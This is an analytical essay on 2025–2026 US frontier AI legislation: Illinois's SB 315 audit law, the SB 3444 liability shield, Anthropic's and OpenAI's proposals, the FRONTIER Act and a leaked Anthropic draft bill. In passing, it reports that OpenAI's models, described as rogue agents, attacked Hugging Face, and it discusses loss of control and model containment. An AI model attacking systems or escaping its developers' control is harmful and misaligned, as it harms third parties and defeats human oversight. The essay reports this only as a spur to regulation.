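This reasoning works best under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically does not matter when companies engage in highly dangerous activities. Under negligence law, a court has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have bought the safeguard, so the government still has to judge the right level of safety, though only after the accident. By then the court has more evidence, but jurors may think a danger was obvious when few people had seen it coming.

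The companies therefore have a good case against strict liability for every misuse of a model, but a much weaker case for SB 3444, because a careful developer already has a defence to a negligence claim. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed a partial remedy for disasters too costly for a developer to pay for. Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. This would give developers a financial reason to prevent the larger disasters. But the remedy works only if smaller failures happen first and courts can estimate how much worse they could have been.

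### What SB 315 requires

Legislators put the text of SB 315 into an older bill that had been idle since April 2025. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later without amending it (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate sent to the House uses the thresholds and much of the wording of California's law. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most duties start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later.

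| Duty | What Illinois requires | Compared with California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Much the same |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers publish one by release; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments, in machine-readable form | Much the same content as California |
| Independent audit | Large developers hire an outside auditor every year | Neither state requires one |
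| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same 72 hours as New York; California allows 15 days |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Much the same |
| Registration | Large developers file a yearly statement of ownership and contacts, and share the cost of running the law | California has no equivalent |
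| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff, with an anonymous internal channel at large developers | Stronger internal reporting duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Fines | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | California's limit is always $1 million |

Illinois also copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

A developer may instead comply by following a federal standard, but only if it requires equivalent outside audits. SB 3444 would have accepted a voluntary agreement with a federal agency.

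### What the auditors will check

Auditors must check whether a developer has followed its framework, published its reports and avoided misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to read it on its premises and forbid copying. Their report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

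An auditor with this access could have determined whether OpenAI had privately assigned the risk tiers that the Midas Project found missing from its safety reports.

However, the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but a developer can still replace a demanding auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

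In committee, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified that auditors must have demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier safety, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). The trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

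TechNet had a point, because the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and nobody has established any for frontier safety. The vaguer a developer's framework, the more judgement its auditor will need. Auditors at least have about a year and a half to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

State officials may see less than the auditor does, because SB 315 gives the attorney general access to the audit report only with the developer's permitted redactions. They might need a subpoena to get the evidence behind a worrying finding.

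### One attack under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer's published protocol calls for a one-week test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon. The developer's competitors use a longer test that would have revealed the danger. The developer runs the short test, finds nothing and releases the model. An attacker then uses the model to make a chemical weapon that seriously injures 120 people in Chicago, each of whom suffers losses of $2 million. Assume a jury would consider the short test careless but not reckless.

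**Under ordinary negligence law,** the victims can sue for $240 million. As in the earlier power company example, the hardest part would be proving that the developer owed them a duty of care. Illinois courts consider how foreseeable and likely the injury was, how hard it would have been to prevent, and the consequences of placing that burden on the defendant. If the victims have a 30% chance of winning, the developer's expected cost is $72 million.

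Under SB 3444, the developer would owe nothing, since it published its protocol and followed it. It could have owed more for a less harmful attack. If only 90 people had been injured, the liability shield would not have applied and the victims could have claimed $180 million.

**Under SB 315,** once its duties take effect, the developer must report the attack within 72 hours. It pays no fine because it kept its promises, however inadequate they were. The victims can't sue for a breach of SB 315 itself, but they can still sue for negligence and may have better evidence. They could use the developer's framework to show how short the test was, and its competitors' frameworks to show what other companies considered necessary. A careful developer could use the same documents to defend itself.

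The table shows what the developer would owe if the victims proved negligence.

| Facts | Ordinary negligence law | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 injured; developer ran its test | $240 million | Nothing | $240 million, no fine |
| 90 injured; developer ran its test | $180 million | $180 million | $180 million, no fine |
| 120 injured; developer skipped its test | $240 million | $240 million, or probably nothing if it had agreed to the EU code or a federal testing agreement | $240 million, plus a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |

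In the last case, an auditor might also have discovered the missing test before the attack.

### Who got SB 315 passed

In his December 2026 post, which 凤凰网 carries in translation, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in bringing about the strongest law in the country. His claim about the law's strength is well supported, at least among the three state laws on frontier safety. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* called Illinois's SB 315 the strictest such law to date when it passed. Illinois did not provide for detailed rules, which New York's new office can write, but it is the only one of the three states to require outside audits.

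The claim about Anthropic's role is harder to check because Schweikert does not report who asked for which changes to the bill. The company testified for the bill and was one of several parties whose requests shaped the amendments, along with the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project and Senate Republicans. The amendments set rules for auditors, but they also delayed the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no new civil liability.

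Anthropic does not seem to have originated the audit requirement. Representative Daniel Didech's earlier House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, already provided for third-party audits, and Didech later sponsored SB 315 in the House. OpenAI also testified in favour of SB 315. In a June essay quoted by Fudan University, Amodei had described Anthropic more modestly as "helping to pass" the bill, which fits the public record better.

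New York's experience suggests that support from Anthropic and OpenAI mattered in Illinois. New York legislators dropped a similar audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The industry also lobbied hard in Illinois, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part, and the audit requirement survived. On this evidence, OpenAI deserves some of the credit too.

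The American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said that audits would be expensive for start-ups with few or no lawyers. But the bill's threshold was $500 million in revenue, and a company above it can afford lawyers. Kudon's stronger argument was that more AI companies will pass that threshold as the industry grows. He also complained that Illinois had departed from a plan for three states to follow the same framework. Leading the Future's advocacy arm endorsed SB 315 only after it had passed.

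OpenAI said it supported the bill as a step towards a national standard for the most capable models. Transformer inferred from the two companies' endorsements that they did not expect compliance to be onerous. OpenAI had wanted protection from lawsuits in April, but it was willing to support a transparency law without it.

A later proposal in Massachusetts would have gone further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks. Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI had accepted yearly checks on whether it kept its promises, but was apparently less willing to let a state require frequent outside assessments of its models' dangers.

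## The 2026 proposals to go beyond transparency

On 10 June 2026, two weeks after Illinois legislators passed their audit bill, Anthropic proposed giving governments the power to block dangerous AI models. A year earlier, it had campaigned for laws that let each developer set its own level of safety. OpenAI and two members of the House had published their own federal proposals the week before Anthropic's. By September, OpenAI was also asking Congress for binding rules.

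### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Amodei explained the change in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic released with its proposal. He still thought it had been right to start with disclosure while the form of the risks was unclear, but he wrote that now "the risks are clearly here".

Amodei's main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year. Anthropic said they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A company can use such a model to fix flaws in its own software, but an attacker could use it to break into hospitals or power grids. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from models acting on their own not long after.

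Events had not unfolded as the argument for disclosure predicted. SB 53 had been in force for five months, but Amodei cited nothing that regulators had learned from it. The evidence he said had changed the situation came from his own company's model. The science of testing had not matured either, since Anthropic conceded in its proposal that a mature system of independent evaluation did not yet exist. Waiting had become more dangerous, which by the earlier arithmetic is a good reason to stop waiting, even though legislators were perhaps only slightly better placed to write a correct rule.

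Amodei also gave a political reason, writing that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic's modest requests in 2025 therefore reflected a guess about what legislators would accept as well as a judgement about the science. The company had stressed the scientific reason at the time.

### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's (2026) proposed Advanced AI Framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would cover only those that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer that had not yet sold anything.

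Covered companies would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish safety frameworks and system cards, much as California already requires, and a report on their overall level of risk every six months. They would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. They would have to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, a gap that also weakens SB 53.

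Anthropic's 2025 proposal had no outside check on what companies reported. Its 2026 proposal would require each company to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's risk assessment. Illinois's auditors, by contrast, only have to check whether a company has kept its promises. Anthropic also recognized that companies would shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggested that an agency could rate the evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

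Other provisions would require companies to protect their whole development environment from outsiders and disloyal staff, and to regularly attack their own defences to find weaknesses. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. Anthropic gave no rate, but at 1%, for example, a company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

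Amodei compared the power to block models with the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before they enter service. The framework itself is looser. It offers policymakers a menu of options, and a company would not need a permit to release a model. An agency could step in if:

- the company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
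- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggested that, to prevent political abuse, the agency might have to go through a court and might be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk. With that second safeguard, a dangerous model could stay on the market if both the company and its evaluator had missed the danger.

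Anthropic also proposed that Congress override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the specific functions that the federal law covered. Under its proposal, complying with the federal law would not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. These terms would rule out the weak federal ceiling that critics feared in 2025 and a liability shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444.

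### The two House proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors licensed by CAISI, the federal testing body. The auditors would have judged both whether a framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws aimed at AI development for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

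A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the plan's "aggressive auditing regime". After seven weeks of revisions, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July.

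The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers. All of them would have to publish a short report with each new model and report safety incidents. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly compliance audits. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to let licensed assessors judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

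| Provision | Anthropic's framework | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether safeguards are adequate | Independent evaluator, regularly | Licensed auditor | Licensed assessor at least every six months, for very large developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, with several possible designs | None listed in the sponsors' summary | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk |
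| Highest fines | Tied to global revenue | $1 million a day | $1 million a day per violation; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| State laws | Overridden only by an equally strong federal law | Laws on AI development overridden for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports overridden permanently |

Daily fines would give companies a much stronger reason to comply. In the earlier example, deterring a company from skipping a safeguard took $100 million in fines and other losses, and fines under SB 53 made up only 1% of that. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 100-day violation could bring a $100 million fine, enough to deter the company even without lawsuits or bad publicity.

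The bill would also close the largest gap in the state laws' incident rules by counting a loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

### How assessors would judge a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks it has a 1% chance of contributing to a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $60 billion, so the model fails. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 3%.

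The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticised OpenAI's June federal blueprint for relying on evaluations and audits that depended on methods that "do not yet exist". The companies had made the same point in 2025 to argue against safety standards.

The FRONTIER Act deals with the problem by leaving the methods out of the statute. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors, and each applicant would propose its own tests. An assessor would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had passed turned out to lack adequate safeguards. Assessors, unlike developers, would be almost immune from lawsuits, so an assessor that carelessly passed a dangerous model could lose its licence but would not usually have to pay damages.

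The developer would have to publish the assessment's findings, with redactions, and tell the assessor how it planned to respond. The assessor would then give an opinion on whether the plan was good enough. A poor assessment would not itself bring a fine, and a developer could in principle ignore the assessor's advice. The Commerce Department would know, though, and its rules might make some corrections compulsory.

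The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could limit how vague or lax they may be. No state law leaves this task to a federal expert body. But the office could raise the size thresholds and not lower them, so if better training methods made a dangerous model possible with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### The emergency power

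The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop developing or releasing a model, or even using it internally, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without warning if the danger was too urgent to allow it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

The company could demand a hearing within the department, but courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. If a model earned $5 million a day, the company could lose $225 million before a judge considered whether the order was justified. The proposal would give officials more discretion than Anthropic wanted, since the Secretary could act on the department's own view of the risk. In return, no other federal official, including the president, could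 restrict a company's model on the same grounds.

### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. States would keep their general laws, including negligence law, and their rules to protect children. State attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

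For the largest developers, the bill would replace three weaker state laws with a strong federal ceiling. Its main flaw is timing. If it became law on 1 January 2027, California could lose its power to enforce safety frameworks that day, but the federal requirement to publish one would not begin until a year later, and the assessments of adequacy would begin later still. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, asked Congress to keep the state laws in force until their replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

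The bill also falls short of Anthropic's terms for overriding state law. Its compute threshold is ten times higher than Anthropic's, its fines do not grow with revenue, and it does not name automated AI research as a risk. It is, however, stricter than the company's framework on incident reports. Anthropic's own draft bill, which became public in October, would show how firmly the company held to its terms.

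Trahan's office collected praise for the bill from people who often disagree about AI regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he expected it to be hard to pass. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked that it was light-touch and left smaller companies alone.

Congress had done little with the FRONTIER Act by the autumn. House leaders referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to consider it that month and hoped to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). A separate Obernolte bill, to give CAISI a legal basis, had cleared the House Science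 Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### OpenAI's support and the other companies

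On 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told legislators that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits, CBS News reported. Six days earlier, Lehane (2026) had set out the company's reasons in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He argued that voluntary commitments were no longer enough because AI was starting to speed up AI research itself. He pointed to the abilities of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and wrote that Congress should not let the perfect become "the enemy of the good".

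In the same post, Lehane endorsed four California bills, two of them on independent assessors and auditors. He said OpenAI had reconsidered some of the four because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That overstates OpenAI's support, since Lehane wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking him to accept European or federal commitments instead.

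OpenAI was backing a different plan in the Senate at the same time. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical, fearing that the talks would let the industry police itself. If both plans had advanced, OpenAI could have ended up with the milder one after publicly supporting the stricter one.

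The positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz on the FRONTIER Act are unclear. Trahan's list of supporters includes no AI company, but it came out within a week of the bill's introduction and names only the supporters her office chose to quote. The five firms' records on state bills are also weak evidence, since a company's position can change a lot within a year, as OpenAI's did.

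### Whether the evidence or the politics came first

The dates should help to show whether the companies moved because the evidence of risk had changed or because stricter laws had become likely. The main events were:

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal propose compulsory government testing before release | Politics |
| First half of 2026 | Mythos Preview finds thousands of serious vulnerabilities | Evidence |
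| March 2026 | White House asks Congress to override state laws on AI development | Politics |
| May 2026 | Illinois legislators pass yearly audits | Politics |
| 1 June | President Trump signs an order giving the government a larger role in AI security | Politics |
| 2 June | OpenAI publishes its federal blueprint | Company |
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan publish their first draft | Politics |
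| 10 June | Anthropic proposes a power to block models | Company |
| July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Evidence |
| 23 July | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Politics |
| August | California announces an investigation of OpenAI | Politics |
| September | OpenAI calls for binding federal rules and backs parts of the FRONTIER Act | Company |

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, and the Institute for Security and Technology lists the events of early June in order.

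Anthropic's motive isn't clear from the dates alone, because its proposal followed both the evidence from Mythos Preview and a week of political activity in Washington, and Amodei cited both. The content of the proposal is better evidence. Anthropic's ideas went "far beyond" anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, whereas a company that wanted to head off a strict law would have offered something milder than the bills on the table. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published six days earlier apparently included no power to stop a model. Anthropic asked for one, and insisted that states keep their powers unless Congress passed something equally strong.

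This fits the sincere explanation better than forestalling, but a company could have made the same proposal to improve its reputation. Amodei described a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI. A company gains goodwill by asking for strict rules, and sees little risk in asking if it doubts that Congress will pass them. Critics had made this complaint about OpenAI's call for licences in 2023.

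OpenAI's record looks more like an attempt to forestall government action. Altman turned against prior approval in 2025 despite growing evidence of danger. In 2026 the company published its blueprint the day after the White House order, and it asked for stricter rules after California began investigating the company. On the day of Lehane's post, Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about its rogue agents and demanded mandatory independent audits.

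The attack on Hugging Face was also direct evidence of risk, so someone at OpenAI could have changed their mind about regulation for good reasons just as regulation became more likely. Both companies were also preparing to go public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Investors tend to prefer predictable rules, which gave both companies a commercial reason to want a federal law that year.

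### Whether the rules would protect Anthropic's lead

Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic had asked for regulation before it led the market, which partly rebuts the accusation, but it asked for much stricter regulation afterwards.

Delaying releases for testing can favour a market leader, which can keep selling its older model in the meantime. Suppose a new model would earn either the leader or a challenger $8 million a day, and the leader already earns $5 million a day from an older model that the new one would replace. A 60-day delay would cost the leader $3 million a day, or $180 million, while a challenger with nothing else to sell would lose $480 million. Anthropic's framework does not require companies to wait for an evaluator before each release, so this advantage would arise mainly if legislators chose a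 stricter version, closer to aircraft certification.

Other parts of the proposal would hurt the leading company more than its rivals. Fines tied to revenue would be largest for the company with the most sales. A power to block dangerous models would threaten the most capable ones first, and Anthropic had just presented its own model as the leading example of the danger. Most start-ups would fall below the thresholds.

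The accusation is strongest for open models, as it was in the dispute with David Sacks. Under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluator would consider a model's risk with its safeguards in place, but users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. An evaluator would therefore be more likely to find a significant risk in an open model than in an equally capable closed one. That judgement may well be correct, but it would also remove free competitors to Anthropic's products. OpenAI, which also sells access to closed models, took more care to avoid the accusation. Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and noted that OpenAI had signed the industry letter on open models that Anthropic did not sign.

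## Anthropic's leaked draft bill and the dispute over its record

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. In June the company had said that Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own Advanced AI Framework. The draft set out in legal language what Anthropic was willing to offer legislators, and several safety advocates thought it far too weak.

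The 37-page draft was unfinished. Its drafters last edited it on 29 September, leaving the "Findings" section empty and penalty amounts blank or in brackets, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026). The draft doesn't name Anthropic, but a company spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

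### What the draft would have done

The draft applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations and included a revenue threshold of $500 million. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days.

Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluator had to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc. Hashim points out that evaluators could certify themselves as qualified. The department could not set standards for them, or for what counts as a safe model.

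The government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block one, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a single federal court in Washington, which could have suspended the model for an initial 45 days.

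Judges normally give some weight to an agency's technical judgement, but under the draft the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have had to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency or official could have suspended a model.

The draft would have overridden state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would have kept their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection. But their legislatures and courts could not have suspended a model on the grounds of catastrophic risk.

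Suppose an evaluator discovers on a Monday that a model already on sale gives workable help with a biological weapon. The evaluator has until Thursday to tell the Commerce Department, which must then build its own case. If the court takes a week to decide, the public can use the model for ten days after the discovery. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order the company to withdraw the model on the day the department learned of the discovery.

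### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act and the June framework

| Provision | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a federal licence, which they can lose | Independent and qualified, under standards set by government and industry |
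| Frequency of evaluation | Every 180 days | At least every six months, for the largest developers | Regular |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Imminent catastrophic risk | Significant risk of catastrophe, or missing or inadequate reviews |
| Who decides | A federal court, on Commerce's petition | The Secretary of Commerce, with little court review at first | An agency, possibly through a court |
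| Power to update standards | None for evaluators or model safety | Broad, held by Commerce | Expected to develop with the science |
| Fines | Amounts left open | $1 million a day per violation | Tied to global revenue |
| State laws overridden | Disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, plus state orders suspending models | Disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Only those covered by an equally strong federal law |

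The draft was stricter than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Its compute threshold was ten times lower, and Hashim credits it with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

The gap between the draft and Anthropic's own framework is harder to explain. In June Anthropic had asked for a power to block models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". Axios reported that Amodei wrote at the time that releases "should be blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards. Under the draft, a model that met no such standard could stay on the market until the government proved that a disaster was imminent.

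In June Anthropic had offered a court as one option and suggested that legislators start with a lighter approach, then adapt it as models advanced and evaluators improved. The draft adopted the lighter approach, but only Congress could tighten it, because the Commerce Department could not write new standards and the states could no longer pass their own.

### The critics' objections

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had worked to pass SB 53 with Anthropic's support, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He argued that it "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court to restrict a frontier model. This seems right for state courts, because the draft could have removed their power to do so in any lawsuit based on catastrophic risk. The plaintiff in Hawaii who wants a judge to pause OpenAI's products relies on that power.

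Calvin also complained that the draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. The omission matters less than it seems, because the department's petition would be based entirely on that danger and the judge would hear about it anyway. But a developer's lawyers could still point to the omission in a close case.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticised the rules for evaluators, saying that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He had found a similar weakness in Illinois's law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) proposed rulemaking as the remedy, because a federal department could license auditors and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock's example was xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only cursorily.

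Bullock's overall position is more mixed than Calvin's. In July he called Obernolte and Trahan's first draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws on AI development made it harmful on balance. He would have accepted a "one-to-one" exchange, in which Congress replaced state disclosure, audit and incident rules with robust federal versions. By that test, Anthropic's draft did fairly well on which state laws it overrode but badly on what it replaced them with. Nat Purser of AVERI made a similar complaint, saying that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least be able to evolve.

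The draft bill's 50-person threshold limited only the federal government's power to block a model, and victims could still have sued. The headline of Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) wrongly implies that a company could kill 50 people without consequence. SB 53 uses the same number, but only to define which risks a company must write about. Under the draft, the federal government could not have blocked a model that threatened 40 people.

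### Anthropic's four-point reply

By 19 October Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had answered the critics on X. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill. He said the draft had gone to a small number of them and did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He then responded to four criticisms.

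Cimino said that any federal preemption of state law should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that Anthropic would revise the draft to match its framework. States would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that placed no limits on regulation.

Anthropic wanted courts to be able to halt a model quickly in an emergency, as they can already act on urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals. But Cimino called the power to halt a model "substantial" and wanted protection against its abuse. He accepted that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever did.

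**Risk thresholds.** These came from California law. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider them.

Updates were the last of the four. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that future policy proposals would deal with some of the draft's other problems.

Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He accepted that a company may circulate a compromise instead of its ideal bill, but thought that offering this one as a starting point showed how much Anthropic was willing to give up. He also rejected the comparison with workplace safety, where a mistake does ordinary damage, and noted that even there the government can get a temporary court order before the employer is notified. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

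An example shows why the standard of proof matters. Suppose that suspending a model for 45 days costs its developer $225 million and its users $900 million, and that the model could contribute to a $100 billion disaster. Suspension is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than about 1.1 percentage points. If a judge took "imminent" to mean that the disaster was more likely than not, the model would stay on sale at any risk between 1.1% and 50%. A judge might read the word less strictly, but the developer would have a strong incentive to argue for the stricter reading.

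### The Fable order and the fear of executive power

Some critics thought the draft reflected fear of the government more than greed. Hashim described it as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch", and Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone.

Anthropic had reason to be afraid. Earlier in 2026, the government had blacklisted the company after a dispute over military uses of its models. Then on 12 June, two days after Anthropic proposed a legal power to block dangerous models, the Trump administration used export-control law to forbid the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. According to Bullock, this meant in practice that Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

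Bullock objected to how officials had issued the order. They had apparently been caught by surprise and had improvised with powers not designed for AI, giving the company no due process. He did not decide whether the order itself was wise, because people disagreed about how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He concluded that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework. Mowshowitz agreed and added that the order had permanently damaged relations with American allies.

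This history helps explain several parts of the draft. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on Fable, and the FRONTIER Act would give the head of that department the Act's emergency power. A company that had just been through this might well insist on a judge, and might also prefer to choose its own evaluator and deny the department the power to write new rules. However, Anthropic had already suggested similar limits in its June framework, so its caution was not only a reaction to the Fable order.

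Cimino's explanation that the draft needed to override state laws to win votes in Congress is more plausible than the explanation that Anthropic feared the White House. That fear does not explain the override, because a company worried about a hostile president would normally want the states to keep as much independent power as possible, and California, New York and Illinois had not tried to shut Anthropic down.

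The draft also might not have prevented another order like the one against Fable. It barred other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said it did not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. If he was right, the administration could have used the same law again. The draft would then have made it harder to block a dangerous model through the courts, but would not have protected Anthropic from the kind of improvised order it had reason to fear.

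### Amodei's two essays on pacing

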